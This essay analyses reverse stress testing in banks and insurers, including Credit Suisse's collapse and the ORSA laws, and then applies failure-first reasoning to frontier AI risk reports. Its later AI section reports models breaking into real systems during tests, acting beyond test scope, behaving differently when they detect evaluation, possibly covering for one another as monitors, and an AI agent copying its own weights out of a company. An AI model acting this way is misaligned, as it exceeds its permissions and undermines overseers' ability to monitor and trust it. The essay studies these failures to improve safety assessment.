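The authorities' plan for winding up or restructuring Credit Suisse dealt mainly with losses. Converting the group's bonds into shares would have left it with CHF 111.2bn of capital to absorb losses but would have raised no cash. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning months before its rescue. Those marks were for being ready to fail in an orderly way, though a client could easily have taken them to mean that the bank was safe.

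### Knowing in advance and selling in five days

FINMA asked Credit Suisse for emergency measures in April 2022 and told the bank in July that its proposals were inadequate. That summer, months before the first run, FINMA also told the bank to prepare for something close to a reverse stress scenario, in which investors did not believe in its new strategy or it failed to raise capital.

The warnings did not save Credit Suisse. FINMA blames this partly on its limited powers, since it can't impose fines and has no regime for holding individual senior managers responsible. The parliamentary committee agrees that FINMA made ample use of its supervisory tools with little result, but adds that it very rarely issued formal rulings and sometimes repeated the same request for years, so managers could treat its letters as open to discussion. Switzerland also lacked a permanent law allowing the state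 to guarantee large emergency loans to a bank, and the government had to create one by emergency decree on 16 March 2023.

Still, the preparation affected how Credit Suisse failed. From the autumn of 2022, FINMA pressed the bank to prepare for a sale of the whole group, including an emergency sale. The bank resisted, but by March it had set up a data room where a buyer could examine its books. FINMA thinks UBS could hardly have completed its checks in time without this work. The takeover took five days and needed large state guarantees and CHF 168bn of central bank loans by the end of March.

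This is roughly the benefit the FSA had in mind in 2008. An earlier sale might have achieved more. By November 2022, Credit Suisse already considered a sale of the group its best option, but it did not name possible buyers other than UBS until Saturday 18 March 2023, the day before the deal. Those buyers were apparently interested only in parts of the bank.

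## Whether the exercises changed what firms do

Credit Suisse set up its data room because its supervisor, FINMA, pressed it for months to prepare for a sale. This is one of very few public cases in which planning for failure led to a practical step before the firm failed. There seems to be no published study that isolates the effect of reverse stress tests on firms' decisions. The nearest evidence comes from the American ORSA laws and from ordinary stress tests of banks.

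### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a decision that a firm made because of the exercise, such as buying a hedge, closing a business line, cutting a limit or rewriting its plan. The records would need to show that managers had intended something else until they saw the result, since a firm can easily credit the exercise with a decision it would have made anyway.

The other kind of evidence is statistical. When a rule covers only some firms, researchers can compare how risk changes at covered and uncovered firms after the rule starts, a method called difference-in-differences. If risk falls by 5% at covered firms and by 3% at similar uncovered firms, the rule may explain the difference of two percentage points. The method works only if risk would have changed equally in both groups without the rule.

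One firm's inaction is weak evidence of whether it took the exercise seriously, because a firm can search honestly for its weak points and decide to accept them.

### Why there is so little of it

Firms submit their reverse stress tests in confidence, so outside researchers can't match a scenario to what the firm did next. The UK rule also took effect for nearly all banks and insurers at once, in December 2010, so few similar firms were left outside it for comparison. Capital requirements for banks rose over the following years, and a bank that was safer in 2015 could have been safer for that reason alone. The best comparison was probably between the larger investment firms, which the rule covered, and the many slightly smaller ones it left out, but nobody appears to have published one.

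Counting failures wouldn't settle the matter, because they are rare. Suppose that 100 firms outside a rule each have a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, and that the rule halves this for another 100 firms. After ten years, a researcher would expect five failures in the first group and two or three in the second. There would still be a 23% chance that the covered firms failed at least as often as the others.

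### What American insurers did after the ORSA laws

The American ORSA laws are easier to study because states adopted them in different years, mostly between 2013 and 2017, and exempted small insurers. The laws also came without a comparable rise in capital requirements.

Krupa (2024), in *Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness?*, found that insurers significantly reduced aggressive tax planning after the laws took effect. In Krupa's view, managers had underestimated the other risks of such planning and learned about them when the law required them to assess risks across the whole firm.

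The second study, *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?* (Hills, Hribar and Krupa, 2025), found that an insurer's chance of incurring at least one penalty for an insurance violation in a given year rose by 6.5 percentage points after it came under an ORSA law. These violations include delaying claims, miscalculating payouts and overcharging customers. The study followed 139 publicly traded insurers from 2007 to 2019 and compared those that had just come under a law with those that were not yet covered or were too small to be covered.

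Hills and colleagues think that managers had been overestimating the cost of getting caught. One insurer's 2014 risk report, prepared for its ORSA, rated regulatory risk as medium in likelihood but low in impact. A manager reading this may well conclude that the firm has been too careful. The rise came about two years after the laws and was larger at insurers with complicated businesses (11.3 points) and at those with earlier violations (10.7 points).

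The increase in violations is unlikely to be the result of ORSA reports helping regulators catch more of them. An insurer files its report only with its main state regulator, and the increase showed up clearly in the other states, where regulators did not receive it.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Forty-nine states had adopted the law by 2017, so nearly all the remaining comparison firms in the last years of the study were small insurers, and large and small insurers may have diverged for other reasons. The explanation that managers learned about their risks is also hard to refute, because almost any change would fit it. Managers who learn that a risk is bigger than they thought should take less of it, and those who learn that it is smaller should take more.

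Still, the two studies together are good evidence that the ORSA laws affected insurers' decisions. They don't show that insurers became less likely to fail. The increase in violations was concentrated among insurers that had reduced their overall risk, so some may have become safer while treating their customers worse. As with the incentives described earlier, people outside the firm bear most of the harm.

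### Share prices and surveys

Researchers have also asked whether managing all of a firm's risks together, known as enterprise risk management (ERM), makes the firm more valuable. Estimates from studies of firms that chose to adopt ERM range from a 20% gain in value to a 5% discount. These comparisons are unreliable because firms that adopt ERM voluntarily tend to be larger than other firms and differ from them in other ways.

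In *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption, incorporation by rating agencies*, Eastman and Xu (2021) looked at insurers' share prices on the dates when American regulators moved towards the ORSA model law. They concluded that from November 2011 investors rewarded insurers that already had enterprise risk management and penalised those that didn't.

The figures in their 2015 draft, *Market Reactions to Enterprise Risk Management Adoption*, give only weak support for this. The draft covers 31 to 34 insurers with ERM and 11 to 15 without. It reports 60 average returns for the six dates from November 2011 onwards, and seven are statistically significant at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about six, although all seven are in the predicted direction. Neither group's shares moved significantly around the day regulators finally adopted the model law. The draft also prints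 identical figures for the insurers without ERM on two dates nine months apart, presumably a copying error. Even a clear result would not show how insurers responded to the law, only what investors expected from it.

Surveys of risk officers are more favourable. In a Spanish survey, *Enterprise risk management and Solvency II* (2020), chief risk officers said the new regime had improved their companies' governance. Carrier Management (2016), an American trade magazine, reported that the ORSA had prompted insurers without risk reports to the board to start them. That is a real change that a researcher could check. But the ORSA gives risk officers more standing, so they aren't neutral judges of its value. *US insurers expect less benefit from Orsa than European firms*, a Risk.net article, reported that almost 90% of insurers expected the exercise to be useful. This is weaker evidence still,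 because the insurers were only describing what they expected.

Mariano Selvaggi, a consultant quoted in Financier Worldwide's *Extracting business value via ORSA* (2017), said an ORSA may not affect decisions because rerunning an internal model before an acquisition can be slow and expensive. Selvaggi also called reverse stress testing a particular weakness.

IAIS's *Aggregate Report of Peer Review of Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes* (2024) rated 63% of participating supervisors as largely observing the international standard and 28% as only partly observing it. Few had fully implemented comprehensive ERM and ORSA requirements. The ratings cover supervisors' rules and practice, so they are weak evidence about insurers' decisions.

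### What ordinary stress tests did to banks

Researchers know much more about ordinary supervisory stress tests. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, found that tested U.S. banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. Zeng and Shapiro, in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, report that the banks also charged more for loans and cut back on commercial property and credit card lending. But Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) found no change in banks' portfolios after the test results came out.

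*The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used confidential ECB data to study the 2016 test. It measured credit risk by the average risk weight on a bank's exposures, which fell about 4.2 percentage points more at tested banks than at untested ones between 2015 and 2017. The tested banks were much larger, but the result held when the researchers compared banks of similar size. It also held for two other measures of risk, which matters because banks that use their own models can sometimes lower their risk weights without becoming safer.

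To find out why banks reduced their risk, Kok and colleagues counted the topics supervisors raised during the months they spent challenging the banks' projections, and measured how long the discussions lasted. Banks that were challenged on more topics, or for longer, reduced their credit risk more. These banks had not been riskier at the start. The researchers found no similar effect from higher capital demands or from publishing a bank's results. In the later version of the paper, they add that the scrutiny reduced risk only at banks with a strong culture of risk management.

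A fall of 4.2 points in average risk weight is meaningful, but it doesn't always make failure less likely. The invented bank has an average risk weight of 60% and could cut this to 55.8% by moving £4.2m from loans into government bonds. Its capital ratio would rise from 13.3% to 14.3%. But it would then lose more whenever interest rates rose, and if loan losses and rates are uncorrelated, its yearly chance of reaching the £5m failure point would rise from 1.6% to 2.2%. Researchers who measured only credit risk would count the switch to bonds as a success.

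The exercise in this literature most similar to a reverse stress test is the ECB's 2024 test of banks' resilience to cyberattacks. It started from the assumption that an attack had got past every preventive measure, and tested how the bank would respond and recover. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that after the ECB announced the test, banks that had lagged behind on cybersecurity raised their spending on it by about 80% relative to their peers. The increase was larger where supervision was more intense. The consultancy iason's summary of the study adds that banks replaced outdated systems and worked to keep specialist staff.

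Some of the banks that were behind would probably have caught up anyway. New EU rules on digital resilience applied from January 2025, and banks with weak systems had the most to do to meet them.

### Why the results don't carry over

The tests differ in ways that could easily affect what banks do afterwards.

| Exercise | Who writes the scenario | Effect on capital demands | Results published by bank | Effect found |
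|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supervisory tests | Supervisor | Direct | Yes | Less lending to riskier borrowers in most studies |
| EU-wide test, 2016 | Supervisor | Informs guidance | For some banks | Risk weights down by 4.2 points |
| ECB cyber test, 2024 | Supervisor | None directly | No | Laggards' spending up by about 80% |
| ECB reverse test, 2026 | Each bank | None from the scenario's severity | No | Not yet known |
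| UK firms' own reverse tests | Each firm | None directly | No | No study found |

An American bank that does badly in the official test may have to hold more capital, which gives it a reason to drop risky loans beforehand, but a British bank that writes an alarming reverse stress test has no such reason. The European findings are more encouraging, because they suggest that questions from supervisors can change banks' behaviour without a capital penalty. But in those tests the supervisor wrote the scenario and could compare the banks' answers. A bank that writes its own scenario can avoid subjects it doesn't want to discuss.

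### Improvement, paperwork or pressure

One could read all this as a sign of real improvement, as mere paperwork, or as a benefit that appears only where supervisors press.

Reviews of firms' submissions give good support to the view that the exercises were just paperwork. Seven Swedish insurers, for example, assessed their own capital needs at exactly the amount the formula gave. But that view can't explain everything, because American insurers changed their tax planning and their treatment of customers after a law that only required them to assess their risks and report in confidence. Those changes also count against the idea that nothing happens without pressure. Neither had much to do with the risk of failure, though, which is what a reverse stress test examines.

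For that risk, pressure from supervisors looks like the best explanation so far. Scrutiny was associated with lower credit risk in 2016 and with more security spending in 2024, and Credit Suisse prepared for its sale because FINMA insisted. This evidence applies only indirectly to reverse stress tests, and supervisors may also press hardest where they expect a bank to respond.

### A study that supervisors could run

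The ECB already has most of the information it would need to find out whether its 2026 reverse stress test changed what banks do. It has the 110 submissions from the test, loan-by-loan data on lending to companies, and records of its discussions with the banks.

Researchers could list the exposures that each bank identified as dangerous in its scenario and follow them until the end of 2028. Suppose one bank named its loans to shipping companies in the Gulf and then cut them by 20%. Banks that had the same kind of loans but did not name them cut theirs by 12%, perhaps because of the war. The first bank also cut its other lending by 3%, while the others cut theirs by 1%. The first bank cut its shipping loans by 8 percentage points more than the others, but 2 of those points may reflect the bank cutting its lending more in general. The other 6 might be due to the exercise.

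Researchers would then split the results by how hard supervisors pressed each bank, using the same kind of measures as Kok and colleagues.

| If the exercise brings | Named exposures, little follow-up | Named exposures, intensive follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Fall | Fall by a similar amount |
| Paperwork | No extra change | No extra change |
| Benefit only under pressure | No extra change | Fall |

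Working with individual exposures matters because 110 banks is a small sample. Comparing average risk between two halves of the group would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The effect in the 2016 test was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

A bank might name loans it already planned to get rid of, so the researchers should check whether it had begun to cut them before the exercise. They should also apply the bank's 2026 scenario and 2026 model to its 2028 balance sheet. If the loss has dropped from 3 points to 2, the bank is safer against that scenario, and it can't have produced the improvement by changing its model, as SVB did. Some useful preparations won't show up in loan data, such as pledging collateral to the central bank and testing whether the bank can borrow against it, so the study should track those separately.

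Supervisors don't choose at random which banks to press, which weakens the evidence. The ECB could fix this in its next exercise with little extra effort. It would give every bank with a serious weakness prompt attention as usual, but randomly choose half of the rest to have detailed follow-up meetings in the first six months, while the other half waits a year. Supervisors can't meet every bank at once anyway, and comparing the two halves at the end of that year would show what the meetings achieved.

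## Applying failure-first reasoning to AI safety assessment

The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish assessments of the harm those models could do. These assessments resemble an ORSA because, in both, the firm describes its own risks and judges its own defences. The experience of banks and insurers may therefore help AI developers write better assessments.

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed reverse stress tests for AI developers by name. An online article, *Country-Wide Reverse Stress Test*, applies the method to a country, with rapid AI progress as the trigger. Fixing the trigger in advance makes it closer to an ordinary stress test. *InvThink* (2025) describes a technique in which a language model lists possible harms before it answers a question. This is also backward reasoning, but about a single answer rather than a company's decisions. Extending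 the method from banks to AI developers is therefore mostly inference rather than established practice.

### Choosing the failure point

A bank's reverse stress test starts from the bank's own failure. For an AI developer, harm to outsiders is often a better starting point, because the developer could go bankrupt without hurting anyone, or contribute to thousands of deaths and stay in business.

Lawmakers and developers have already described some failures that an assessment could start from. SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm", of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI instead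 lists four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A short list of dangers can leave out a way to fail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its August 2026 report around three dangers: misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend), AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the core of Anthropic's report leaves out cyber risk. A developer that started from the EU's list would have to search for a failure involving cyber risk.

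Developers also set capability thresholds well short of any catastrophe. These work like a bank's capital requirement, which a bank breaches while it can still act. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed it had not reached this threshold.

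*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but says the models might well have crossed the threshold.

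Suppose the best estimate is 1.95 and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds two is then 43%, or somewhat less if the estimate tends to be too high. "Not yet by a factor of two" describes the central estimate fairly but conveys those odds poorly. A developer that wants an early warning should act when the chance that the true figure exceeds two reaches, say, 20%.

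An outsider can also choose the failure point, as the ECB did for its 110 banks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came close to doing this. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and focused on one outcome, a "rogue deployment", which broadly means AI agents running inside a company without its knowledge or permission. Using the same outcome makes companies easier to compare, but each company still has to look for its own particular failures.

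### Writing the scenarios

Engineers already have methods that start from the loss. In systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts first list unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls the system, look for unsafe control actions, and write scenarios for how each could happen. For an AI developer, an unsafe control action might be approving a model for internal use before anyone has tested it.

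A safety case runs in the opposite direction from failure-first reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have to write one. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment has much the same form. It rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably contain much of what remains, and that the company has thought of enough threats.

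An analyst can test such an argument by assuming the catastrophe has happened. At least one claim must then be false, and the analyst has to explain why the evidence for it still looked good. Anthropic gives four arguments against severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the present models, and its tests of them. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, all four would mislead the company only once in 10,000 cases. But if models could recognise tests and behave well in them, several arguments might fail at once. A 2% chance of a common cause that made all four misleading would raise the figure to about 1 in 50. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer should spend more time on what the arguments share than on each one separately.

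The claim that the company has thought of enough threats is the hardest to test, because a search cannot find threats that its model leaves out. A bank's search, for example, cannot find a run if its model has no variable for withdrawals. To address this problem, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It calls for an institution that steadily moves events out of the last group.

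In their process, writers produce detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers use the combined results. The process is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme, whose 2024 questionnaire described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injuries, even though no such attack had occurred.

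In the simplest version of the model, losses from randomly arriving events add up, so the expected yearly loss is the sum of each event's yearly probability times its cost. Suppose writers describe two AI disasters, and underwriters estimate that one has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cause $20bn of damage, while the other has a 1 in 2,000 chance and would cause $200bn. The expected yearly losses are $40m and $100m, for a total of $140m. An analyst who used only past events would estimate this total at zero.

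The underwriters' probabilities would be little more than informed guesses, but a decision may not require accurate ones. A safeguard that costs $30m a year and halves the chance of the larger disaster is worth buying if that chance is above about 1 in 3,300. The underwriters could be wrong by a third without changing the decision.

Carpenter and colleagues also want the writers to work independently of the underwriters. This seems wise, since people tend to find their own vivid stories too convincing, and someone who has to price scenarios may avoid the ones that are hard to price. The terrorism example supports only half of the proposal, because the questionnaire asked insurers for losses but not probabilities. The process also starts with an event and works forward to the loss. To make it a reverse stress test, somebody would have to give the writers the outcome, such as 1,000 deaths,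 and ask for the most believable routes to it.

### Searching without a loss formula

The invented bank could calculate its most likely failure because it had a loss formula and a distribution for its risk factors. AI developers have no agreed version of either. They mostly look for failures by testing and use red teams to find inputs that make a model misbehave.

Testing alone cannot rule out very rare failures. If a model does a million tasks without a disaster, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in a million. If customers give it a billion tasks a year, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 3,000 disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

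Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a disaster without first finding an input that causes one. The Center, a nonprofit, writes M(x) for the action that a model M suggests when it receives the input x. A detector, C, decides whether the action is catastrophic. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from a distribution D

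Here D describes the inputs the model is likely to receive, or those a red team might try. It plays roughly the same role as the distribution of loan losses and interest rates in the bank's case.

A neural network processes an input in layers. The researchers start with a probability distribution over inputs, such as a multivariate normal, and approximate how each layer changes it. They then use the final distribution to estimate the probability that the detector fires.

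In the Center's example, the detector fires only if an action is extreme in 20 particular ways at once. If researchers find an internal feature behind each of these, and the features are independent and each active for 1 input in 100, the probability that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing.

The weak point is the assumption that the features activate independently, just as correlation was the weak point for the bank. If a model sometimes decided to cause harm, that one decision could activate all 20 features together. If this happened for one input in a million, the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ would be too low by a factor of 10³⁴. The Center expects a deceptive model to cause disasters far more often than an honest one for this reason, so a good method would have to detect the common cause.

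The results so far are modest. When the Center wrote the proposal, it had not beaten importance sampling, in which researchers deliberately draw unusual inputs and then correct for the bias this introduces. In October 2024 two of its researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, found that importance sampling did better on small language models than extrapolating from the network's internal activity, and that both did better than random testing. The Center also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. An AI developer therefore can't calculate its most plausible disaster and has to rank its scenarios by judgement, as the life insurer did with its court ruling.

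### Would the safeguards work in that scenario?

An AI developer's equivalents of management actions include filters that block dangerous questions, software that monitors what AI agents do, and the option of withdrawing a model. Any of these may fail in the scenario where it is needed, even if it works under normal conditions.

Monitoring is a good example. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

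That is a thorough search if Claude is an honest reviewer, but it is much weaker evidence if the models are misaligned and cover for one another. A reverse stress test would therefore have to give the search less weight, or repeat part of it with human reviewers or another company's model.

A safeguard can also be missing without anybody knowing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Any assessment that relied on those filters during that time was too optimistic, even if its reasoning was careful.

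Managers must also be willing to use emergency measures, and Credit Suisse's managers were reluctant to use its emergency borrowing. An AI developer could be just as reluctant to switch off a model that its customers use to run hospitals or payment systems, so the developer should decide beforehand who can order the shutdown and what those customers would do without the model.

### From stolen weights back to decisions

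A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Suppose the failure is that a criminal group uses a stolen copy of a dangerous model to plan an attack. This example is invented and does not describe any company's defences.

The developer might place the failure point at the attack, but the moment when the copy leaves its network is better. Nobody can recall a stolen file. Filters, monitoring and account bans protect the developer's own service, so they do nothing about a copy on the thief's computers, and the thief may be able to train the model to stop refusing requests. Working back from that moment gives a fault tree:

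```
A complete copy of a dangerous model leaves the network
└── ALL of these happen:
    ├── The developer has trained a model with dangerous abilities
    ├── AT LEAST ONE of these happens:
    │   ├── An outsider takes over an account that can read the weights
    │   ├── An employee or supplier misuses access to them
    │   └── An AI agent inside the company copies them
    └── The transfer finishes before anyone stops it
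```

The last branch can be quantified. If the weights take up one terabyte, sending them out at one gigabyte per second takes 17 minutes. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the system that stores the weights to five gigabytes a day, the transfer takes 200 days, or 50 if the thief can compress the file to a quarter of its size. A security team that needs a month to notice an intruder would be too late to stop the 17-minute transfer but could stop either of the slower ones.

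| Decision | When it must be made | Routes it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Delay training, or remove dangerous material from the training data | Before training | All |
| Let fewer people, suppliers and AI agents read the weights | Before the weights exist | All, but none completely |
| Limit outgoing data | Before the weights exist | All, if the limit covers every exit |
| Rehearse detecting and stopping a transfer | Before the weights exist, then regularly | All |
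| Improve the filters on the public service | Any time | None |

In this scenario, almost every useful decision comes before the model is finished, so a review just before release is too late. The developer should ask before training whether its security will be good enough for the model it expects to build. Tighter access controls slow down the developer's own researchers, which is presumably why such decisions need senior managers and not only the security team.

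Some actions would still help after a model's weights were stolen. The developer could warn the authorities, and if the model was good at finding software flaws, it could tell software makers which flaws to fix first. A developer that publishes its weights, as many Chinese companies do, chooses to give up control of them permanently. It can skip the branches about theft, but it has even more need to know what the model can do without safeguards.

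### Risk reports compared with ORSAs

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of the company's reports, put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the company's rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change SiliconANGLE attributes to the recent security incidents.

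| | EU insurer's ORSA | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Why the firm writes it | The law requires it | Mainly the company's own policy |
| How it expresses risk | Mostly in money | Mostly in words such as "low" |
| Who checks it | A public supervisor | METR, by agreement with the company |
| What the checker can do | Demand changes or extra capital | Publish criticism |
| What the public sees | Very little | A long report with redactions |

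The public can learn much more from Anthropic's report than from an insurer's ORSA. But an insurer that calculates its needs at £125m has given a figure that others can check, and "low" is harder to prove wrong. Cotra (2026), who worked on a METR investigation of an incident at OpenAI, similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims across the industry about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish far more of the underlying evidence.

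METR's reviews have repeatedly supported Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the reasoning behind it. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

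In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples omitted from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

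Safety that comes from limited capabilities shrinks as models improve, much as the motor insurer's cover shrank each year as its business grew. A reverse stress test would estimate how much more capable a model would have to be to make the rating wrong, and establish whether the company expects to train one before its next report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, which is a long time when each new model can be much stronger than the last.

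AI reviewers and insurance supervisors also differ in their access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review and did neither. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is respectable, but outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust. Insurance customers also have to trust their supervisor, but the supervisor has legal powers and does not need the insurer's permission to look.

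In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and compared the arrangement to supervisors sometimes working inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority seems right, but the research on European stress tests linked lower risk to intensive questioning and not to higher capital demands, so an evaluator without powers may still help if the company has to answer its questions.

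### What would show that a report changed a release

AI risk reports seem to have no equivalent of the use test for insurers' internal models. The best evidence that an assessment influenced a decision would be a dated plan to release a model, followed by an assessment that led the developer to delay the release or strengthen safeguards.

Public evidence so far suggests that incidents have changed developers' decisions more than reports have. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic changed its security and training practices after models broke into real systems during tests. According to Cotra, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed some of their training after such incidents. METR's reviews have coincided with changes to the documents, which are welcome but don't show that any decision changed. In March, for example, METR (2026) reviewed two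 versions of a report on the risk of sabotage and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the newer one.

The best candidate for a release that an assessment changed is Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists delaying Mythos among the costly choices Anthropic made for safety. Outsiders can't tell whether a formal assessment caused the delay or managers would have waited anyway. Critics in the same exchange point out that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, but it also makes a report's effect harder to observe, because no result now leads automatically to a particular decision.

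A developer could check with little effort whether its safety assessments affect its decisions. Before each assessment, it would record the planned release date, intended users and safeguards, and deposit the record with an outside evaluator. Afterwards, it would record what changed and why. If 12 releases passed without any changes while the models grew much more capable, the assessments would probably not be affecting decisions. A few changes would be encouraging, unless managers had padded the original plan to make room for them, as an insurer's managers can.

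### Objections and replies

Insurers can price car accidents because they have seen millions of them. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, which is a good reason to distrust any precise probability of one. The lack of precedent is a weaker reason to avoid reverse stress tests, since the weight-theft example led to several decisions without using a probability.

Developers are also starting to collect near misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The rate applies only to this test, in which the Institute had deliberately allowed internet access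 and the usual safeguards were off. Even so, assessors can no longer dismiss a scenario involving such behaviour as unimaginable.

A more serious difficulty is that models may behave differently when they notice a test, whereas a loan's chance of default doesn't depend on whether an analyst is watching. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic did not estimate how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, so the tests could make a model look better or worse than it is.

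Starting from failure helps a little in assessing AI safety. The analyst assumes that the model passed every test and then caused harm, and asks which defences would still have worked. A limit on outgoing data would have, because it doesn't depend on the model's intentions, but a reassuring alignment test result would not. The method doesn't show how likely the scenario is, and someone who already believes the tests may dismiss it.

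Like banks, developers have strong commercial reasons to dismiss such scenarios, and a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. The gap between Anthropic's public and private descriptions of its research speed-up is small, but the public one was more reassuring. Two lessons from banking seem to apply. Someone outside the company should choose the failure point, and a company should not be penalised for describing a severe scenario. Neither measure removes the incentive to release first. Removing it probably requires rules that also bind competitors.

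The hardest problem is who decides how much risk is acceptable. SYSC 20 left that decision to each firm. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, notes that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The astronauts know the risk and agree to it. Engineers apply much stricter limits when an accident could poison a nearby city, whose residents have not agreed to the risk.

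An AI developer's risk appetite is a poor guide for the same reason, and a worse one when several companies each apply their own. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 10%. Each company could truthfully report that its own risk was low. Only a public authority, or an agreement among the developers, could set a limit on the total risk.
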